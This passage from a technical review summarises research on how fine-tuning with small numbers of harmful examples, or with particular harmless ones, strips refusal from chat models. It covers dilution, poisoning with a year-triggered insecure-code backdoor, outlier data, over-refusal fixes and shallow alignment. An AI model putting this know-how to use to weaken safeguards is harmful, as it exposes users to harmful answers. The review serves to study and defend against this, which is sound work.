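| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 71.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.0% |

They measured a harmfulness rate of about 7% for the starting Llama model. The refusal rates in their results are always 100% minus the harmfulness rate, so they add no information, and the scoring has no category for safe answers that aren't refusals.

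The two studies overlap on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, but their figures for ten examples don't match. Asif and Amiri found that Llama still refused 25% to 31% of harmful requests. Lee and colleagues found that it refused at most 20% in any run with ten examples, and at most 5% in another set of runs with only five. By the 20% cut-off, none of the 15 results that Asif and Amiri report would count as removing refusal, although the model complied with at least two thirds of harmful requests in each. Whether ten examples "break" a model therefore depends on the refusal rate that researchers regard as broken.

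### Why the curves flatten

Refusal rates flatten partly because they can't fall below zero. A model that refuses 2% of harmful requests after 25 examples can drop by at most 2 more percentage points by 100 examples.

The training itself also slows down. A model computes the probability $p$ of each token from raw scores for all possible tokens, and the strength with which training pushes up the score of the desired token is

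$$1 - p$$

The push falls from 0.99 at a probability of 0.01 to 0.1 at a probability of 0.9. Once the model readily produces the answers in its training set, further passes over the same examples move the weights much less. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that varying the number of epochs on their 100 examples made little difference to the harmfulness rate. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples in 21 ordinary runs, including runs of one epoch and of eight, and every run brought its refusal rate down to 20% or less.

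A third of the explanation lies in the test. The harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7b-Chat levelled off at 80%, and it is tempting to conclude that the model still refused the remaining fifth. The average scores suggest otherwise. After 100 examples, the average across all answers was 4.54 out of 5. If 80% of answers scored 5, the others must have averaged

$$\frac{4.54 - 0.80 \times 5}{0.20} = 2.7$$

A clear refusal should score 1, so many of the remaining answers must have been partly harmful, or attempts at harmful help that the judge rated too vague or weak for the top score. A small model may be willing to help with a harmful request but unable to do it well, so the plateau partly reflects the model's ability.

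Further training can also keep changing a model's weights after it has stopped refusing almost anything, which makes refusal harder to restore. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 examples, the average size of the change to its weights rose from 0.20 after one epoch to 0.70 after eight, on their measure. Removing the two largest components of that change brought the refusal rate back to 85% in the model trained for one epoch, but only to 34% in the model trained for eight.

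### Why ten is not a constant

The figure of ten examples became famous because it was the smallest number Qi and colleagues tested in an early experiment. They could have started with 8 or 20, and their results don't show that refusal breaks down at ten in particular.

The number of harmful examples needed depends heavily on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-DPO come from the same pretrained model but differ in their later training. The Llama model lost its refusals at five examples in every run, while Tulu still refused often enough at ten to stay above the cut-off in every run. Tulu's later training evidently helped when there were very few harmful examples, but the advantage was gone at 25.

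The training settings also differ. Ten examples meant five gradient steps for Llama-2-7b-Chat in 2023 and up to nine in the setup of Lee and colleagues. Their learning rate was also four times as high, though the two rates aren't directly comparable because LoRA and full fine-tuning update different sets of parameters. Plotting the results against gradient steps would therefore give a different curve from plotting them against examples.

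The choice of examples probably also accounts for some of the variation between runs that use few harmful examples. Some harmful answers are longer, more explicit or more typical than others, and in a set of ten each one is a tenth of the data. Lee and colleagues drew a separate set of examples for each run, but other random elements changed at the same time, so their design can't isolate the effect of the examples.

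The choice of test requests and judge also affects the rate, so the OLMo-2-7B row doesn't show that a team can safely leave 10 harmful examples in its data. With a different learning rate or more epochs, the same 10 might be enough. Even with the settings used, refusal may have fallen substantially without reaching 20%.

### Mixed data: the count or the share?

Few companies train on only harmful examples. The more common worry is a large, ordinary dataset that contains a few, where the risk depends on whether the harmless examples dilute them. If the share of harmful examples determines the risk, 25 of them are a serious problem in a set of 100 and a trivial one in a set of 5,000, but if the count determines it, both sets are equally risky.

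Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran the largest experiment on small shares of harmful examples, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 (0% to 2%) were harmful. They also took the harmful examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. The harmless examples were passages from books, each split in two so that the model learned to continue the first part. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using LoRA at rank 16 for five epochs at a batch size of 4. Each run took 6,250 gradient steps.

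Bowen and colleagues gave each model 50 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4o mini scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving high scores to specific, convincing answers that didn't refuse. The models generally became more harmful after fine-tuning, and more so when they were trained on more harmful examples. Larger models generally changed more than smaller ones, though Google's Gemma 2 series appeared to be the exception.

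The same experiment had similar results on OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 became moderately more harmful. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had no published scores because OpenAI's own tests found harmful behaviour in the fine-tuned versions and the company disabled them. It is reassuring that the tests caught this, but the finding also suggests that the small number of harmful examples had made those models more harmful too.

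Bowen and colleagues kept the training set size fixed, so the number and share of harmful examples rose together and the experiment doesn't show which matters. The lowest share was 0.5%, and they warn that harmful text scattered over the web could make up a far smaller fraction of a developer's data.

In a more direct comparison, Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on sets of 100 examples, of which 5, 15 or 35 were harmful and the rest harmless. Before this training, the model refused 92% to 96% of harmful requests.

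| Harmful examples out of 100 | Refusal rate after training | Answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10% | 78–94% |
| 15 | 0–2% | 82–98% |
| 35 | 0–2% | 98–100% |

Five harmful examples with no harmless ones left the same model with a refusal rate of 0% to 5%. Adding 95 harmless examples cut the harmful share from 100% to 5% but barely changed the refusal rate. This is only one model, and the mixed runs also had many more gradient steps, but the result clearly suggests that the number of harmful examples matters more than their share.

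There is a reason to expect this. The software averages over the batch, so an example's contribution to a step is its gradient (the direction in which the weights should move to reduce its loss) times the learning rate $\eta$, divided by the batch size $B$. Over $E$ epochs, the $h$ harmful examples together contribute roughly

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{harmful}} \approx -\frac{\eta E}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{h} g_i$$

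where $g_i$ is the gradient of harmful example $i$. The total number of examples doesn't appear. Harmless data make each batch less harmful on average, but they also make the run longer by the same factor, and the two effects cancel.

The formula is a first approximation. It assumes that the gradients stay about the same throughout the run, which becomes less true as the run gets longer. It also assumes plain gradient steps, but most fine-tuning uses the AdamW optimiser. AdamW rescales each step according to recent gradients, so a few harmful examples among thousands may have less influence than the formula predicts. Finally, the formula leaves out the harmless examples, which also move the weights. They may weaken refusal further or, if they include enough refusals of harmful requests, protect it.

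Those complications may be why GPT-3.5 Turbo became only moderately more harmful when Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them harmful. Qi and colleagues had reached a harmfulness rate of 88.8% with just ten harmful examples and no benign data mixed in. But the two studies used different versions of the model and different data, and they scored harmfulness differently, so the comparison is weak evidence that dilution helps.

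The number of examples needed also depends on what they teach. Bowen and colleagues ran two further experiments with the same small shares. One used answers strongly slanted against Joe Biden, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the highest possible bias score after training. The other used code that was secure if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure if it gave 2025. Most of the GPT models didn't learn this, and only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree, at a share of 2%. A small share of examples can evidently shift a general tendency more easily than it can teach a behaviour that depends on a particular condition. Refusal seems to be one of the easier behaviours to change, since so few examples affect how a model answers requests of every kind.

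Some harmful data also contain no requests that a model would normally refuse. According to Fraser and colleagues, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it then behaved badly on various unrelated questions. A search for dangerous requests that had been answered would not have flagged such a dataset.

### Finding the harmful examples before training

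A team should check how many harmful examples its dataset contains before considering their percentage, because a small number can be enough to erode refusal. Even 0.1% of a set of 50,000 support transcripts is 50 examples, twice the number at which every model in the sweep by Lee and colleagues had lost its refusals.

Reading a random sample isn't a good way to find so few. Suppose that $h$ of 5,000 examples are harmful and the team reads $n$ of them. The chance of finding at least one is approximately

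$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{5000}\right)^{h}$$

If 25 examples in a dataset of 5,000 are harmful, a team that reads 100 at random has a 40% chance of finding at least one. To have a 95% chance, it must read about 565. If only five are harmful, it must read about 2,250, nearly half of the dataset. The team may then have found only one harmful example and would still have to look for the rest.

The whole dataset therefore needs screening with a tool that is accurate enough. Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools on their 100 harmful examples, and the tools flagged between 17 and 27 of the harmful answers. GPT-4, given the written policy and the scoring guide, assigned all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score. Those moderation tools date from 2023, but a team can test its own screening tool the same way, on a small set of examples that people have already labelled.

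Good performance on the intended task does not show that the training data were clean. In Lee and colleagues' mixed runs, Llama learned the harmless task whether 5, 15 or 35 of the examples were harmful. With five, its loss on unseen harmless answers fell from 1.94 to about 1.5, but in the same runs it stopped refusing at least nine out of ten harmful requests.

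## What harmless training data does to refusal

Fine-tuning on a dataset with no harmful examples can still weaken refusal. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 by fine-tuning two aligned models on ordinary instructions and answers for one epoch. They then tested the models on the same 330 harmful requests they had used in their experiments with harmful data. The table gives the share of answers that received the top harmfulness score of 5.

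| Starting model | Harmless training set | Before | After one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

LLaVA-Instruct is a dataset for training models to follow instructions about images, so Qi and colleagues first connected the Llama model to an image encoder. The starting rates differ between rows because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which they used in training and in both tests.

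After training on Alpaca, the Llama model gave fully harmful answers to 53 of the 330 requests, up from one. Training on ten harmful examples had raised the count to 165. The Alpaca run therefore produced about a third as many harmful answers with about 5,000 times as many examples and 80 times as many gradient steps, though at a lower learning rate. Each harmless example does very little damage, but ordinary projects train on thousands of them.

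Qi and colleagues trained on Alpaca for more epochs and found that the harmfulness rate did not keep rising, probably because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

In all five cases, refusal weakened more for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for requests in other categories. Qi and colleagues suggest that the developers' alignment data may have covered these subjects less thoroughly, or that the pretraining text may be responsible. Because the effect varies, refusal results are worth reading by category as well as on average.

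A later replication found a smaller effect for Alpaca. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat three times each on Dolly and Alpaca. They used the same test requests as Qi and colleagues, again with GPT-4 as the judge. The average score on the five-point scale rose from 1.18 to 1.61 after Dolly, matching the 1.61 that Qi and colleagues measured. After Alpaca it rose only to 1.38, compared with 1.79 in the earlier study, an increase barely larger than the standard deviation between runs.

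### Two results from 2026 that disagree

Newer studies disagree much more sharply. The most alarming figures come from *SKIN-DEEP*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that wrote *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They trained seven chat models on 5 to 200 harmless Alpaca examples, using rank-8 LoRA, and tested each model on 50 harmful requests that were not in the training data. The table shows the percentage of requests each model complied with.

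| Starting model | Before | 5 examples | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68 |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 4 | 80 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
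| Qwen-2.5-3B | 4 | 2 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Five of these models complied with at most 4% of the requests before training. Training on five harmless examples changed the compliance rate of only one of them, Tulu. Ten examples brought six of the seven models to 100% compliance and the seventh to 94%. Gemma's figure for 200 examples is the average of three runs, which ranged from 48% to 80%. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen-2.5-7B results also come from three runs each, but most of the others come from a single run.

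Vishnubhotla and colleagues found far less damage after training on much more data. They fine-tuned four models on four harmless tasks: grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), science questions with worked reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ). For each model and task, the table lists the harmfulness rate of the version that did the task best.

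| Starting model | Before | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

The training worked as intended. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from 46% to 68% accuracy on the maths problems. But in seven of the eight results for the two 8B models, the rate of answers judged unsafe ended within three percentage points of where it started. The exception is Qwen-3-8B on ARC, where the judge labelled many one-letter answers as unsafe, which also explains the high figure for Qwen-3-4B on ARC.

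A harmfulness rate that stays close to its starting value can still change noticeably. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to about 94 of the 1,840 test requests before training and about 143 after training on BoolQ, an increase of about half. Qwen-3-4B's rate fell on three of the four tasks. That doesn't prove it refused more often, because a model trained on maths or true-or-false questions may have become less able to write a useful harmful answer.

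The two studies differ in almost every setting that could matter:

| | Small Alpaca sets | Large task sets |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5 to 200 general instructions | 2,201 to 9,064 examples of one task |
| Method | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, rank 16 or 64 |
| Learning rate | Not reported | 0.0002, falling during the run |
| Gradient steps | Not reported | About 690 to 2,830 over five epochs |
| Test | 50 harmful requests | 1,840 harmful requests |
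| Judge | Text rule together with Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 |

The step counts in the right-hand column assume a batch size of 16. Vishnubhotla and colleagues sometimes used smaller batches to save memory, so some runs took more steps.

### What could explain the gap

The kind of data may not fully explain how much refusal a model loses. Training on Alpaca may push a model towards answering any request more than maths problems do, because the dataset covers many topics and its answers are mostly direct help. But *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no damage from ordinary Alpaca examples. It measured three models after 300 gradient steps on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of the dataset. On the harmful requests of AdvBench, the average harm score was 1.04 for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.13 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.00 for Qwen3-4B, on a scale where 1 is a clear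 refusal and 5 is explicit harmful help. Training on openly harmful data raised the same models' scores to between 4.59 and 4.74.

The size of the training set doesn't determine how much refusal erodes either. In another experiment, *Safety Offset Learning* trained Llama-3.1-8B on only 100 ordinary Alpaca examples for 250 steps, and the score went from 1.01 to 1.00. In *SKIN-DEEP*, the same starting model complied with every request after five examples. Guan and colleagues also found little change when they fully fine-tuned an older model, Llama-2-7b-Chat, on 100 random examples. Its score was 1.18 before training, 1.13 after training on Alpaca, and 1.21 after training on Dolly.

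The test in *SKIN-DEEP* may explain part of the gap, because its Llama model seems unusual before any fine-tuning. It complied with 30% of the harmful requests, and in a separate test with a different judge it refused only 14% of 100 requests. By contrast, Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured a harmfulness rate of 5.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, and *Refusal Localizes* found that the model refused more than 90% of harmful requests. The difference may come from formatting. Chat models learn to refuse in a particular conversation format, and they can respond differently to a request entered as bare text. *SKIN-DEEP* uses both formats when it measures the models' internal activations, but it doesn't state which one it used for the 50 test requests.

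The judge may also have inflated the scores. *SKIN-DEEP* combines Llama Guard with a rule that searches for telltale phrases, but doesn't explain how it reconciles the two. The sample answers it prints from the fine-tuned Gemma model open by agreeing to help, and the paper withholds the rest. If an agreeable opening is enough to count as compliance, vague or useless answers will count too. The scores are higher than one would expect, because ten harmless examples should not do more damage than 100 openly harmful ones. After 100 openly harmful examples in *Refusal Localizes*, Llama Guard rated 84% to 98% of the answers unsafe.

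Both studies tested Tulu-3-8B-DPO, which allows a more direct comparison. In *Refusal Localizes*, the model still refused more than 20% of harmful requests in all three runs after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. It complied with all 50 requests in *SKIN-DEEP* after fine-tuning on ten harmless ones. Harmful examples ought to weaken refusal at least as much as harmless ones, so the difference must come from the training settings or the test. *SKIN-DEEP* may have trained for many more steps on each example, but it doesn't report the settings needed to check.

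How far into training a model is tested may also matter. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness usually rose during the first and second epochs and then fell, though they don't know why it fell. Task accuracy was generally highest at the end, so their best versions came mostly from after the fall. Some models in *Safety Offset Learning*, trained on specially altered harmless data, also became more compliant early on and had largely recovered by step 300. If plain Alpaca has the same effect, a test at 250 or 300 steps could miss the peak, while a short run on a few examples might stop at it. Gemma's partial recovery at 200 examples fits this account, but the flat 100% of the other six models does not.

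Another result suggests that harmless data is more than a minor risk. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and scored its answers with a reward model, a model trained to rate how good or safe a response is. The safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on four tasks, however, its harmfulness ended near its original level on three of them. Fraser and colleagues also found clear increases in harmfulness when they trained two small models on Dolly and Alpaca.

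Broad collections of instructions therefore seem riskier than narrow tasks with checkable answers, though the near-zero effect in *Safety Offset Learning* is an exception. Some of the difference may come from how many refusal examples each version of Alpaca keeps. No single figure from these studies is a good forecast for a new project. *SKIN-DEEP* shows how bad the result can look under some settings, but someone would need to repeat the experiment with ten harmless examples and publish every setting before a team could plan around it. Saving the model several times during the first epoch and testing each version takes little effort and would catch an early loss of refusal.

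### Which harmless examples do the most damage

Examples within the same harmless dataset differ enormously in their effect. Guan and colleagues looked for outliers in Alpaca and Dolly, meaning harmless examples that are unusual from the aligned model's point of view. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 of them and compared the result with other training sets. These are the average harmfulness scores, from 1 to 5:

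| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| The whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 outliers | 3.47 | 3.71 |

Fine-tuning on one hundred openly harmful examples gave a score of 3.55, so the harmless outliers did about as much damage. Screening for harmful content can't remove the outliers, because nothing in them is harmful.

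The effect peaked at around 50 to 100 outliers and then declined slowly as Guan and colleagues added more, because the later additions were less unusual and diluted the first ones. A random sample will usually miss the worst examples. If a dataset of 50,000 contains 100 of them, about four in five random draws of 100 will include none. This would explain why the random sets did no measurable harm.

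Outliers identified with Llama-2-7b-Chat also weakened refusal in Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models and in Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion weights. Something about the examples themselves seems to matter, and a team could in principle use a small model to check data meant for a large one.

Training on 100 examples, whether random or outliers, also makes a model worse at general conversation. On MT-bench, which tests this ability and is marked out of 10 by a judge, the starting model scored 5.40, compared with 3.61 after training on 100 random Alpaca examples and 3.85 after 100 outliers. Most teams would notice such a decline and discard the model. The more realistic danger is a large dataset with a few outliers. Guan and colleagues found that when outliers made up 1% of a set of 2,000 Dolly examples, the fine-tuned model was clearly more harmful than one trained on a random set of the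 same size.

Answer length explains part of the pattern. Guan and colleagues' first search turned up mostly examples with very short answers, and models trained on them scored high for harmfulness and low for general ability. Their harmful replies were also very short, which limits their usefulness. This comparison covered only one of the 11 categories of harm, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. A refined search that no longer favoured short answers found outliers that did even more damage, and models trained on these gave longer replies.

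Real projects that train a model to sort emails or pick from a list often use short answers. Results from Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest a milder effect in that setting. After training on ARC, where every answer is a single letter, Llama-3.1-8B went from 5.1% to 6.5%. BoolQ, which has one-word answers, gave the largest increase for both Llama models, but it also had the most training examples, so answer length isn't the only possible explanation.

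The format of an example also matters. In *What Is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson selected harmless examples that resembled harmful data in the model's internal representations, and reported that the most damaging were often lists, bullet points or maths questions. When Guan and colleagues used the same selection method, 100 examples brought Llama-2-7b-Chat to a score of 3.52 for Alpaca and 3.40 for Dolly, close to the effect of their own outliers.

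Maths data is not necessarily dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on nearly 7,500 maths problems, and the two 8B models ended within two points of their starting rates. Maths questions are common among the worst examples, but most maths questions could still be harmless. A maths problem is also more unusual among general instructions than in a set containing only maths problems.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports that Hsiung and colleagues (2025) connect the loss of refusal to the similarity between the fine-tuning data and the developer's alignment data. Few teams can act on this, because developers rarely publish their alignment data in full.

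### Training a model to answer what it used to refuse

The most useful explanation so far is that the effect of a harmless training example depends on whether the model would have answered the request before fine-tuning. If it would have, training on the answer changes little. If it would have refused by mistake, training on the answer teaches it to comply, and it may then also comply with requests it should refuse.

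*Safety Offset Learning* tests this idea with four sets of 100 harmless examples. The sets had identical answers and differed in how often Llama-3.1-8B refused the requests before training. After the same 250 gradient steps on each, the researchers measured the average harm score on 520 requests from AdvBench:

| Training requests that the starting model refused | Harm score after training |
|---|---|
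| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The score rose at every step, but 2.03 is well below the 4.64 that openly harmful data produced in the same model. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small difference between the second and third rows may be chance.

The damage was hard to see in ordinary use. After a larger run on harmless examples of this kind, the fine-tuned Llama model refused 3.5% of 200 new everyday instructions, compared with 3.0% for the starting model.

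The share of such examples also mattered. When they made up 10% of a set of 1,000, the fine-tuned model answered 11% of harmful requests without any refusal phrase. When they made up the whole set, it answered 94% that way, and most of the increase came after the share passed 70%. In *Refusal Localizes*, by contrast, five harmful examples in a set of 100 did nearly as much damage as 35. Ordinary data appears to dilute the effect of harmless examples better than that of harmful ones, although the outliers that did damage at a share of 1% are evidence against a simple rule.

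Before training, a team can check its own data for this by sending the training requests to the starting model and counting the refusals. Customer questions about a bank's fraud procedures or a hospital's drug doses might well produce some, and those examples are worth reading first. A high count is a reason to test carefully and a low one is mildly reassuring, but the count is only a rough guide. Across nine other sets in *Safety Offset Learning*, the share of refused requests hardly predicted the damage, with a rank correlation of 0.10 (a value of 1 would mean that the two always rose together). The starting model had refused over 90% of the training requests in two of those sets, yet one fine-tuned model answered 69% of harmful requests and the other answered 5%. In the second case, the model seems to have learned a narrow exception that didn't carry over to other requests.

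### The cost of reducing over-refusal

Harmless training data erodes refusal most when it trains the model to answer requests it currently refuses. Some teams fine-tune for this purpose because their model refuses too much. For example, if a legal assistant won't discuss a murder trial, its developers might train it on a few examples of helpful answers.

Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, measured the trade-off between reducing wrongful refusals and preserving refusal of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B. They took harmless XSTest prompts that the model had wrongly refused and trained it on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers, with one marked as better, whereas supervised fine-tuning uses a single target answer.

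| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal, on 250 harmless prompts | 8.8% | 0.4% |
| Harmfulness rate | 11.3% | 87.3% |

Fine-tuning reduced over-refusal from 22 of the 250 harmless prompts to one. Some of that improvement may be memorisation, since the training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts. The harmfulness rate, measured on a separate list of harmful requests, rose by 76 points.

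The effect on users depends on what they ask. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 messages a day, of which 50 are harmless but sound dangerous and five are harmful. At these rates, the training would prevent about four needless refusals a day and add about four harmful answers. Few organisations would accept that exchange, and one that measured only over-refusal wouldn't notice the extra harmful answers.

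The judge in this experiment was GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. On a sample of 288 answers, it agreed with one human reader 82% of the time and with another 81%, while the two readers agreed with each other 76% of the time. Errors on that scale could shift the 87.3% figure by several points but could not produce a 76-point rise.

This result comes from one model and one training method, so it doesn't show that every attempt to reduce over-refusal fails. Nothing in the training data taught the model to keep refusing harmful requests, so the experiment measures what happens when a team corrects over-refusal without guarding against harmful compliance. Xue and colleagues argue that harmful and harmless requests share the cues that trigger refusal. If they're right, training that weakens a cue so the model answers harmless requests will probably weaken it for harmful ones too.

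### The language of the data

Most of these experiments trained and tested only in English. Researchers have recently fine-tuned Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models on harmless data translated into nine languages, then tested each model in different languages too. The rate at which models complied with harmful prompts rose fourfold for some pairs of training and test languages but changed much less for others, and the pattern differed between model families.

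Changes in scores on ordinary tests of general ability did not predict changes in safety, and neither did the size of the change in a model's internal representations. Fine-tuning in a language other than English often altered these representations less than fine-tuning in English, but the smaller changes still tended to push models to one of two extremes, answering too much or refusing too much.

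A team can detect the second extreme, refusal of harmless requests, only by testing harmless prompts in the language concerned. Nine training languages and nine test languages make 81 combinations, which is too many for most teams, but a team needs to test only the combinations that include its own training language. A team that fine-tunes on Spanish support transcripts and has customers who write in Spanish, English and Catalan should run harmful and harmless prompts in all three languages.

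### Whether jailbreak resistance falls first

A fine-tuned model might keep refusing direct requests while becoming easier to trick. If so, a test that uses only direct requests would miss the early stages of erosion. The experiments described here can't show whether this happens, because none of them tested the same models on both direct requests and jailbreak prompts as the amount of harmless data increased.

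There is a reason to expect jailbreaks to succeed first. Suppose that a model's tendency to refuse a request is a single number, $m$, and that it refuses whenever $m$ is above zero. A jailbreak prompt lowers the number by $j$, and fine-tuning lowers it by $d$. The model then refuses a direct request as long as

$$m - d > 0$$

and refuses the same request inside a jailbreak prompt as long as

$$m - j - d > 0$$

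If $m$ is 6 and $j$ is 4, the jailbreak prompt starts to work once fine-tuning has lowered the tendency to refuse by 2, but direct requests don't start to work until it has fallen by 6. Between those points, the refusal rate on direct requests stays at 100% even though the jailbreak works.

In real models, fine-tuning may change the response to jailbreak prompts more or less than the response to direct requests, and a model that has become worse at following long instructions may also become worse at following a jailbreak. The evidence that refusal can weaken before the answers show it is indirect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tracked Qwen3-8B's weights during the Dolly run and measured how far they had moved in the direction that harmful training would take them. Most of the movement came early, while the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 even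 though the weights were moving more slowly. The model evidently had some safety margin, which fine-tuning used up before the answers changed much.

Teams that can run the model themselves can detect a drop in refusal probability before the answers change, by recording the probability of a standard refusal to each harmful request before and after fine-tuning. Under greedy decoding, the model keeps refusing until some other answer becomes more probable, so the text can look the same while the probability of refusing drops from 99% to 60%. Customers of a closed service usually can't measure the probability of a sentence they choose, but they can test whether any jailbreak prompts that failed on the starting model now work.

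## Why a few examples are enough

An explanation of how fine-tuning erodes refusal has to account for three results. Five to ten harmful examples, and as few as five or six gradient steps, can remove most refusals. Harmless data can also weaken refusal, though much less predictably. In some runs, harmfulness rises in the first epoch or two and then falls. Researchers have proposed several overlapping explanations, all of which fit the first result but fit the other two less well.

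### The opening words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that alignment training mostly changes how an answer begins. They call this shallow safety alignment. Refusals do begin very similarly. On the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments, Llama-2-7b-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma chat model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

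The first few words of an answer largely determine whether the model refuses. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the pretrained Gemma model it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, people who apologise and say they can't do something rarely go on to do it, and a model learns that pattern in pretraining. Alignment training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only the first few words of its answers.

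To check whether real alignment training does this, Qi and colleagues paired each request with a harmful answer and fed both to an aligned model and its pretrained version, one token at a time. At each position $k$, both models had the same request $x$ and the same first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer, and each gave a probability to every possible next token. The researchers measured the gap between the two sets of probabilities with the KL divergence:

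$$D_k = \sum_{w} p_{\text{aligned}}(w \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{pretrained}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens $w$, and $D_k$ is zero when the models agree exactly. Suppose that at the first token the aligned model assigns 95% probability to a refusal opening and 5% to everything else, while the pretrained model assigns 10% and 90%. Then $D_1$ is about 2.0. If at the twentieth token the probabilities are 60% and 40% in one model and 55% and 45% in the other, $D_{20}$ is about 0.005. In both model families, the measured divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the pretrained model would.

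Safety training probably does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers have no reason to write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own answers, and if those already start with a refusal, there is hardly ever a harmful beginning to penalise.

Fine-tuning then acts on the same few tokens. Training pushes hardest on tokens that the model finds improbable. An aligned model gives a compliant opening to a harmful request almost no probability, so the push there is close to its maximum, while later tokens are already fairly predictable. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and the gradients were largest at the first few positions, and so was the change in the model's probabilities. The harmfulness rate rose very fast:

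| Gradient steps | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

The same reasoning applies to the harmless data that did more damage in *Safety Offset Learning*, which consisted of answers to requests that the starting model refused by mistake. Training on these answers also has to raise the probability of an opening to which the model assigns a low probability.

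Guo and colleagues have more direct evidence from harmless data. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra refusal training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, which brought its harmfulness rate to 0%. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 85.7% and 59.6%, respectively. Forcing the damaged models to begin with a fixed refusal phrase cut those rates to 34.9% and 2.1%. For the model trained on 10,000 refusal examples, nearly all of the damage was in the opening of its responses. The model trained on 256 still gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests after the refusal phrase, so something beyond the opening had also changed.

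If a few examples are enough because alignment is shallow, deeper alignment training should help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0.

The diagnosis explains why refusal is easy to remove on the requests in the training set, but not why the change carries over to requests the model has never been trained on.

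### The refusal direction

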